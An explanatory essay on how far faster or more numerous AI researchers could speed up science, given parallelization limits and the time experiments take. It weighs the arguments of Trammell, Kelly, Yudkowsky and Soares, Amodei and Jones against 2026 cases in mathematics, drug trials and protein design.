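Any formula of the form N^λ implies that enough workers can finish a task in as little time as anyone likes. If one engineer would need a year to double the productivity of a robot factory, λ = 0.4 implies that about 630 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. The economist Phil Trammell uses a similar example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) to argue that the usual models are wrong at large numbers. He points out that engineers have to identify improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of engineers with today's tools could fit these rounds into ten minutes.

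Trammell begins with a difference between production and research. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do the same thing twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work produces another copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers are useful only if someone can give them different tasks and combine the results.

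He calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology." One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory's production line, which would let many engineers test their changes at the same time. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, the effective amount of research is set by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the parallelization technology. If today's tools allow only a thousand researchers to work in parallel, the next thousand add nothing until the tools improve.

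What happens after AI systems take over research then depends on how quickly these tools improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. The tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. The usual models then still apply, and progress can keep accelerating as they predict.
2. The tools improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of research effort. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
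3. The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

Trammell thinks that automated research will probably still produce an explosion in technology, but he objects to forecasting its timing with models that leave out the ceiling. His argument is mostly theoretical, and he doesn't estimate how many researchers can contribute with today's tools or how fast that number is rising. If the ceiling is far above the number of copies a company could afford, it would make little practical difference.

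He proposes an experiment in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and find the group size at which additional agents began to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit on useful group size.

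A larger group that gets further also reaches harder improvements, so the experiment would have to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. One solution would be to time how long a single agent takes to reach the same result. If fifty agents achieve in one day what a single agent achieves in ten, they are ten times as fast as one agent on that problem, whatever its difficulty.

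### Copies that share what they know

Estimates of λ from human history may be too low for AI systems, because people are slow to share what they know. Yudkowsky notes that a member of the World Team who understood a position deeply could share that understanding only in words, and that every new scientist needs years of schooling. AI copies could all start with the skills of the best copy. He suspects that institutions are the main reason human science grows so inefficiently, and that a single AI system spread over more hardware need not have the same problems.

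Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights and information, and can share code and experiment records without a training period. He expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. That number would still have a ceiling, which a fast-growing population of copies could reach. Better communication also would not shorten an experiment whose steps have to run in order.

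Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Wang and colleagues' results show that when a model usually gets a question wrong, most of a hundred copies will be wrong and will outvote the few that are right. Today's copies are less varied than a human team of the same size, but Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to vary them more by training them differently and letting them learn from different experiences.

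## Fields that must wait for the world

A model and its copies could have access to every paper on ageing and still lack the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Many software tests finish in seconds, but tests in biology, medicine and physics take much longer because they involve cells, patients and large machines.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly made this objection to fast AI progress in 2008, in *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and two days later has the parts of a molecular factory. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. His argument has four premises:

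1. Existing records lack some of the facts that a solution needs. Reading all the scientific literature would not reveal how a cell ages.
2. Only experiments can supply these facts. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.
3. Experiments on living things and with large machines take wall-clock time, which faster thinking does not shorten.
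4. Simulations do not remove the delay, because someone has to test each simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Someone could accept the first two and still expect enormous gains from speed if every experiment took a millisecond. Programmers, for example, usually have to run a program to find out whether it works too, but this often takes almost no time.

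Kelly supports the third premise by pointing out that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. But his conclusion is about whole research programmes, so it also requires that the experiments depend on each other. If a cure requires a hundred one-month experiments, a hundred laboratories could finish them all in a month if the experiments are independent, but they take more than eight years if each one depends on the result of the one before. Kelly expects that a goal such as immortality would take many generations of experiments, but he doesn't estimate how many a more ordinary problem needs.

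Kelly's conclusion is also more modest than his dismissal of the Singularity suggests. He denies that great discoveries would arrive within a day or a year of the first superhuman AI, but accepts that such an AI would speed up science. All four premises are compatible with biology moving ten times faster, though they are a problem for anyone who expects a mind 10,000 times faster to make biology move 10,000 times faster. Even in the scenario Kelly attacks, the longest step is a two-day wait for a delivery.

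### What researchers wait for

Scientists must sometimes wait for biological processes, the construction of instruments, trials on patients and decisions by institutions. To study an edited gene, biologists often grow a single edited cell into a large population. Many human cell lines divide about once a day, so growing a million cells from one takes about 20 days. Building an instrument can take much longer. The council of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the accelerator's first beam circulated in September 2008, even though CERN already had the tunnel.

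Insilico Medicine (2026) is giving patients a new lung drug for 52 weeks in a trial that began in 2026. Researchers also have to wait for institutions. The biologist Ran Blekhman estimates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award.

| What the researcher waits for | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at s = 50 |
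|---|---|---|
| One human cell to become a million | about 20 days | 2.7 years |
| The Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | nearly 14 years | nearly 700 years |
| A patient to complete the lung drug trial | 52 weeks | 50 years |
| A grant decision | 12–18 months | 50–75 years |

Some of these waits are much easier to shorten than others. Adding hospitals can speed up a trial's recruitment, but each patient still takes the drug for 52 weeks. A funding agency could decide within a few weeks if it changed its procedures. Blekhman lists many similar delays, including ethics approval for research on people and animals, contracts between universities, and peer review, in which finding reviewers can take months and revisions years.

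Part of the wait for an institution is other people's thinking. A reviewer may need a few hours to read an application that has been in a queue for months. To the applicant, all of this is external waiting, but an AI system that reviewed applications could shorten both the reading and the queue. Thinking therefore makes up a larger share of a project when everyone's thinking is counted.

### Mathematics and the wait for checking

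Nobody seems to have timed scientists as closely as Zhu and colleagues timed coding agents, so ranking fields by the share of time spent thinking is partly guesswork, but the two ends of the ranking are fairly clear. In 2013, Yudkowsky cited theoretical mathematics as a field limited only by its researchers' thinking speed, and high-energy physics and astronomy as fields that depend mainly on their instruments. Software is closer to mathematics, though the coding logs show that its waits can be long. Laboratory biology is further from mathematics, and drug development is near the opposite end because even a good idea needs years of trials.

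Mathematicians have to check proofs, though they don't have to wait for cells to grow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it.

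The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, before their breakthrough that August. A year is about 100 times as long as 88 hours, but this ratio doesn't measure s, because OpenAI ran many agents at once and started after hearing rumours that someone had solved the problem. The mathematicians also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied.

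People took much longer to examine the proof than the agents had taken to find it. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. A computer had verified the Lean code within hours. Four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that this code did not correspond to the written proof, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

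On October 6, the day Hansen's team published its finding, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

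OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the results that have no Lean version.

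If a specialist needs a 40-hour week to check one of these manuscripts and the model needs three hours to write it, finding the proof takes only 7% of the total time, so a model that found proofs instantly would save little. One specialist would need about 14 years to check the 719 remaining manuscripts. Mathematicians can avoid the wait by building on unchecked results, but then one mistake can spoil everything built on it, as the sign error did.

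Much of this wait is spent thinking, so AI could shorten it. A system built by the company Axiom has produced a complete, machine-checked proof for an open research problem in roughly 24 hours, its founding mathematician says in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom pairs such proofs with versions that people can read. But a machine check does not show whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

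How long mathematicians need to wait depends on what they want from a proof. If they only need to know that a theorem is true, they can rely on a machine check within a day or so, provided the Lean code states the right theorem. But to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, they have to understand it, and for now that happens at human speed.

### The laboratory that closes at night

Yudkowsky proposes a test of whether researchers or their instruments limit a field. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, the researchers must limit its work more than the instruments do. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of time on their machines, including overnight. He remarks that if astronomers thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Since most laboratories close at night, he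 concludes that instruments do not limit most areas of research.

The test is a good way to find out whether instruments have spare capacity, and roughly how much. A laboratory open 40 hours a week leaves its instruments unused for the other 128, so using them around the clock would give 4.2 times as many hours. Researchers working 50 times faster would soon use up this spare capacity and have to queue like the astronomers, unless the instruments were also idle for much of the working day.

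But spare capacity is little guide to how long one experiment takes. An empty laboratory may still have cells growing in an incubator and a machine sequencing DNA overnight. If a culture needs three weeks to grow, a researcher who never slept would get the result no sooner than one who went home each night. A spare incubator would allow a second experiment but would not speed up the first.

The test also does not separate thinking from manual work. A laboratory may close at night because nobody is there to move liquids between tubes or feed the mice. An AI system that thinks 50 times faster than the researchers but has no robots would not keep it running.

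Faster thinking could bring results earlier even when a telescope is fully booked, though it wouldn't increase the number of observations. An astronomer who gets three nights of observations may spend the next year analysing them, and a faster thinker could finish that analysis much sooner. Yudkowsky also allows that smarter scientists might get more out of the data they already have, or ask better questions.

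He also points out that laboratories have adapted to the speed of human researchers. Engineers have had little reason to build robotic hands that work faster than a person can direct them. If thinking became much faster, instruments would become the main limit, and investors would put more money into improving them. But building a new instrument takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so he accepts that instruments could still hold back a fast AI system for a while. In particle physics, the delay could be more than a decade, judging by the Large Hadron Collider.

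### An AI-designed drug

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that progressively scars the lungs, shows how long clinical trials can take after AI has helped design a drug. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes how the company used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico also uses software to predict the outcome of its trials and to improve the trials.

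Rentosertib already existed by February 2023, when the US Food and Drug Administration gave it a special status for rare-disease drugs, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. In a Phase IIa trial, which tests whether a drug shows signs of working, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on 60 milligrams a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Insilico published these results in 2025.

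On July 7, 2026, the company announced a Phase III trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, and gave the first patient a dose about nine weeks later. The trial is to include 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the trial measures how much lung capacity patients lose per year. The trial's lead investigator told Insilico Medicine that, under favourable conditions, final approval would come three to four years after the start of Phase III.

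If this estimate is right, approval will come in 2029 or 2030, about six and a half to seven and a half years after February 2023. Suppose people without AI would have needed four years to choose the target and design the molecule. If AI had done this instantly, the project would have been only 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. The speed would have doubled only if the early work took people at least six and a half years. The true maximum speedup is somewhat higher, because the later stages include some thinking, such as planning the trials and analysing their results.

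Biology accounts for only a small part of this delay. The 12 weeks of treatment in Phase IIa and the 52 weeks in Phase III make up less than a fifth of the time between February 2023 and the expected approval. The rest is spent preparing the trials, finding patients, analysing results and waiting for regulators. If everything except the treatment were instant, the final stage would take one year instead of three or four. Each of the 47 hospitals has to find about seven patients, so adding hospitals would probably shorten the search.

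While one drug is in a trial, a fast AI system could design hundreds of others, but each would need its own patients. If AI also became better at predicting which drugs will fail, companies would waste fewer trials. That gain would come from better rather than faster thinking, though extra thinking time might help improve the predictions.

### Faster laboratories

Blekhman argues that procedures and institutions, not analysis, set the pace of biomedical research. He discusses two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Both took only hours to read, form hypotheses and interpret data, work that would typically take a research team weeks or months. Early users of FutureHouse's newer system, Kosmos, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. Blekhman accepts that such tools are useful but thinks they speed up parts of research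 that were not causing most of the delay.

In his example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. He contrasts this with the prediction by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up takes less than a tenth of the original time.

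The 5% is only an illustration, and it leaves out much of the thinking in a project, such as designing experiments, analysing data and writing papers. Laboratories also usually keep working while they wait for a grant, so the 12 to 18 months may delay only the project the grant would pay for. The true share of thinking in biology is therefore probably higher, but even if it were 50%, instant thinking would only double the speed of a project.

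Blekhman's best evidence comes from Capable, a San Francisco startup that wants to speed up drug discovery with AI. In 2026, it announced a laboratory that can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the system's six parts designs drugs. The others provide computing infrastructure, make the molecules, check their quality, and test them on cells and mice. To save time, Capable built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI.

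The 24-hour figure comes from the company itself, and a one-day test can reveal only effects that appear within a day. Finding out whether a drug slows ageing in mice, for example, would still take months or years. But Capable's laboratory is also evidence that some waits can be shortened. Kelly is right that a cell's metabolism sets a minimum, but many experiments take far longer because of shipping, queues and paperwork.

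Shorter waits also make faster thinking more valuable. Suppose that each round of drug design takes a person a week of thinking and then four weeks of laboratory work, or 35 days in total. Thinking 50 times faster shortens the round to about 28 days, which is less than 1.25 times as fast. Cutting the laboratory work to one day, with thinking at the original speed, shortens it to eight days, or 4.4 times as fast. With both changes, a round takes about 1.14 days, roughly 31 times as fast. Someone who tested the fast AI system in an ordinary laboratory would greatly underestimate what it could do in a fast one.

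Laboratories also influence which ideas get tested. In a comment on Blekhman's essay, a reader describes an experiment that Robin proposed in its search for a drug against a common cause of blindness. The proposal called for fresh retinal cells and the natural material they absorb, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were easier to get and quicker to work with. The reader adds that if AI systems produce candidate drugs faster than laboratories can test them, the ranking of candidates will increasingly determine which ones get tested. To check the ranking, the reader suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and comparing the two groups' success rates.

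## Whether thought can replace experiments

Premise 3 of the argument for proportional gains requires the fast thinker to find its own ways to shorten or avoid the waits in experiments. A faster laboratory doesn't satisfy it, because that helps anyone who uses the laboratory, however fast they think. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a moderate version of this premise in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. In their comparison, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as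 fast.

They expect faster thinking to speed up research more than it speeds up the shopping trip, because a researcher who thinks more can often run fewer or quicker experiments.

### Ways to save on experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to do this:

1. Work out the answer from observations that already exist.
2. Find a test that is as reliable as the usual one but faster.
3. Run many quick, less reliable tests side by side and combine the results.
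4. Test many things in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
5. Build apparatus that runs the experiments faster.
6. Skip the test and build something that works whichever of the likely answers is true.

The fourth can save many tests. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests. A chemist could instead number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second contains every compound with a 1 in the second place, and so on. Writing 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and 0 for each that doesn't gives the number of the compound that works, and all ten tests can run on the same day.

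*Think Twice* (2013), an essay replying to Kelly's argument against "thinkism", suggests that a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one learns from a thousand. Testing the mixtures achieves about that ratio, provided that the compounds do not affect each other. But no design could work with only nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Once a researcher has found the best design, thinking faster cannot reduce the number of tests any further.

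Combining weak tests also has limits. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. But if the test is wrong because mouse cells react differently from human ones, all 25 will tend to be wrong together.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the sixth method with GPS satellites. They say engineers programmed the satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not, so the satellites would work whether or not the theory was right. This is practical when there are two possible answers, but twenty separate yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million combinations, and few devices could allow for them all.

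Their suggestions for faster apparatus are more speculative. An AI system might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one at a time. It might also design a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that the system would not have to wait for people to carry them out. Either bacterium could save a lot of time, but developing it would also take experiments.

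People already think more before they experiment when experiments are harder to run. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers, who can test a change almost at once, often release software that doesn't quite work and then fix it. Engineers who build space probes get only one launch, so they spend much longer on the design and fit as many instruments on board as they can. This is good evidence that thought can replace some experiments, though it doesn't show how many.

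### What existing data can settle

*Think Twice* gives examples of discoveries that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known balloon flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody discovered cells until 1665. Such cases are easier to spot in hindsight, because we now know which of countless ideas were worth pursuing. Still, a lack of experimental results cannot easily explain a delay of two thousand years.

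Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. During a total eclipse on May 29, 1919, British astronomers photographed stars that appeared close to the sun and found that the sun's gravity bent their light by about as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, and some people accepted it on that basis.

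They put the wait for the eclipse test at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the test. Eight years fits his first prediction of the bending of starlight, from 1911, which gave only half the correct amount. This helps their case, because Einstein corrected the prediction by reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect.

Other theories may be much harder to confirm from old data. Mercury's orbit was strong evidence because general relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to match it. A computer simulation of a cell may contain thousands of adjustable numbers, and many wrong settings could reproduce the same measurements. Einstein also relied on observations of Mercury that astronomers had collected over generations.

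Sometimes the existing data cannot settle a question. Suppose a room has one lamp and two switches. Everyone who has come in has flipped both switches together, and the lamp has come on every time. Perhaps only the left switch controls the lamp, or perhaps only the right one does. Both hypotheses predict every observation equally well.

Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same whether the thinker spends a second or a million years on the problem, although flipping one switch would settle it at once.

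More thinking can still help in such a case. The thinker may remember how electricians usually wire a room, which would change its initial odds. It may also realise that flipping one switch is a quicker test than opening the wall.

### Proteins and an enzyme system

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of a computer replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have often needed months or years to measure one shape. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold can usually predict the shape within hours from the order of the molecules in the chain. But AlphaFold learned from an archive of measured structures that laboratories had been filling since 1971. Fast thinkers without that archive might have had to make many of the measurements themselves.

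In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that if protein structure prediction could be solved as a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual molecules, was likely to follow very soon. DeepMind published AlphaFold's methods in 2021, and nobody has yet built such machines. This is only weak evidence against him, because he was imagining a superintelligence that could use the predictions, and AlphaFold relied on decades of experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones observes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AlphaFold has not sped up drug design very much by itself. Predicting a structure is only one of many steps in designing a drug.

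Computation can also make each experiment more likely to succeed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed a working binder for 14 of 15 targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or 27%, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. At that rate, a laboratory would test about four designs for each success, instead of seven to ten. This saves money, but a laboratory that tests all its designs at the same time does not get its results sooner.

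Adaptyv Bio, which sells laboratory tests of proteins, argues that AI needs to work with the physical world and "not just with a static dataset". The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the binder results support it. Nearly three-quarters of Claude's designs failed, and identifying them required laboratory tests.

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that began with existing data. The company's researchers had asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20. An agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to one of the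 genes. They resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic says this search would take an expert weeks or months. If it would take three months, the agents were about a hundred times faster in calendar time. But if all 950 worked throughout, they put in about 20,000 hours, roughly forty times what one scientist works in three months. The result is therefore evidence of what many agents can do together, but little evidence of how fast each one thinks.

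The researchers got one more result from existing data. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they went back to measurements from a 2022 study of a virus that infects bacteria and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, which the original researchers had not examined. The next step required a laboratory, where human scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found the same kind of RNA. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, or what the system does, and finding out will take more experiments.

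How much of the discovery was Claude's is also disputed. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes, so Anthropic credits Claude only with recognising the wider system. A group at the University of Copenhagen said it had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). One of the group's researchers, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

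Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Claude used the group's work. If Claude found the pattern independently, the search is a good example of getting more from existing data. If the group's findings reached Claude, the 21 hours leave out some of the work that Mestre says his team had been doing for years.

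### Investment in faster instruments

When researchers cannot avoid an experiment, they can still try to build better equipment for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using better methods and equipment.

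If "most" means at least half, the project ran at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as in the previous eleven. The total time fell only from fifteen years to thirteen because the improvements came late. The planners may have counted on some improvement, so the two years saved may understate how much the new methods helped. Researchers who thought fifty times faster would probably have designed the new equipment sooner, but they would still have had to build it and make it work.

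Yudkowsky argues that investors would put more money into instruments once thought is cheap, which is an economic reason to expect more of this. The slow progress of sensors and robots so far may therefore be a poor guide to how fast they could improve.

His own counterpoint is that instruments are slow to build. He compares this delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942. About 0.6% of the neutrons in its chain reaction came out late, and because of this small share, the reaction took two minutes to double. If it had grown as much per generation without needing the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Building instruments might similarly slow down a fast AI system, even if construction were only a small part of the work.

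Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to make advanced tools, but one today could start with laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours, and with the huge amounts of data people have already collected. He jokes that it might complain of waiting 20,000 subjective years for its proteins while four days passed for everyone else, which would require s to be about 1.8 million. Even in the joke, delivery takes days, so his disagreement with Kelly is largely about how many deliveries a project needs.

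### Amodei's estimate for biology

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggested thinking about these limits in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. Economists use marginal returns to labour or capital in the same way, to describe how much a little more of either would add. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains very little from hiring another pilot.

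He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He names five things that could limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, much like the person with the two switches.
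- **Complexity.** Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. If they grow tenfold every week, measuring ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only one week.
- **People.** Laws, institutions and habits restrict what researchers can do.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen over time, except for those set by physical laws. For instance, an AI system might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on animals.

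He bases his prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years on the view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them, many came from small projects with little support, and most do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

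He also believes that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for gene editing. This example is not clear-cut, because some of those years went into experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. Research on Anthropic's enzyme system has only just reached that stage.

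Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. The reason is that some delays stay the same however much work is done in parallel. Suppose each of a thousand cures requires eight consecutive rounds of experiments, each lasting six months. With enough laboratories, researchers could finish all thousand in four years, but they could not finish even one in a single year.

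He makes a similar point about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a drug has twice the effect, a trial usually needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. Better drugs would therefore shorten the search for patients, though each patient would still need time to respond.

Amodei calls his forecasts guesses, and he runs a company that would profit from them. He also assumes that AI does nearly everything biologists do, including planning experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out. An AI system that only analysed data would achieve far less.

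### Jones's model

Jones tries to calculate the answer to Amodei's question. In his model, the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the field. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the last of these. When σ is zero, extra thought cannot make up for a missing experiment. As σ rises, extra thought can replace experiments more easily.

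Suppose that the tasks AI performs account for a share c of a laboratory's budget, and AI becomes m times as productive at them for the same money. For any σ below 1, the laboratory's rate of progress rises by

gain = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / m^(1 − σ))^(1 / (1 − σ))

When σ is zero, both exponents equal 1, and the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − c) + c/m). This is Amdahl's law, except that c is a share of spending instead of time, and m measures productivity instead of speed.

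The table shows what a laboratory would do with the same total budget if thinking became fifty times as productive. The laboratory starts out spending half its budget on thinking and half on experiments.

| σ | Amount of thinking | Number of experiments | Gain in progress | Gain with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 times | 1.96 times | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 12.4 times | 1.75 times | 3.1 times | 4 times |
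| 2/3 | 21 times | 1.6 times | 3.9 times | 8 times |

When σ is 0.5, the laboratory cuts its spending on thinking from half the budget to about 12% and spends the rest on experiments. The 12% still buys 12.4 times as much thought as before. Yudkowsky describes this shift of investment, but here it can at most double the number of experiments, because experiments already took half the budget. Bigger gains would require a larger budget or cheaper experiments.

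In the same row, progress rises 3.1-fold with only 1.75 times as many experiments, so extra thought reduces the experiments needed per unit of progress by 43%. Even unlimited thought would reduce them by only half, or by three-quarters if σ were two-thirds.

Jones links Amdahl's law to an elasticity of 0.5. That is correct if the laboratory must keep spending the same amount on each task. In the formula above, the laboratory can move money to wherever it helps most, so the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 is higher than under Amdahl's law.

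The right value of σ is uncertain. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found elasticities below 1 in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it examined, and about 0.5 in the typical field. But that study measured how the contributions of different team members combine. Thought and experiments may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than team members are.

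He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He takes this as a sign that the elasticity is low. It could also mean that such calculations were only a small part of the work. If they took 1% of the budget and the elasticity σ were as high as 1, a billionfold improvement would raise progress by only 23%.

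In Jones's model, how many tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them. In one of his examples, people's work accounts for two-thirds of the budget and σ is 0.5. If AI took over a quarter of that work and every machine became infinitely productive, progress would be at most four times as fast. If AI took over 90% of the work, the maximum would be 225 times. Both figures assume that even microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely productive. If ordinary equipment that AI cannot improve accounted for a sixth of the original budget, the maximum in the 90% case would fall from 225 times to about 18.

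In the model, Amodei's tenfold acceleration would require the tasks that AI cannot improve to account for less than 10% of the original budget if σ is zero, less than 32% if it is 0.5, and less than 46% if it is two-thirds. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics. Amodei is more optimistic about biology mainly because he expects AI to take over much more of the work, including running the laboratory.

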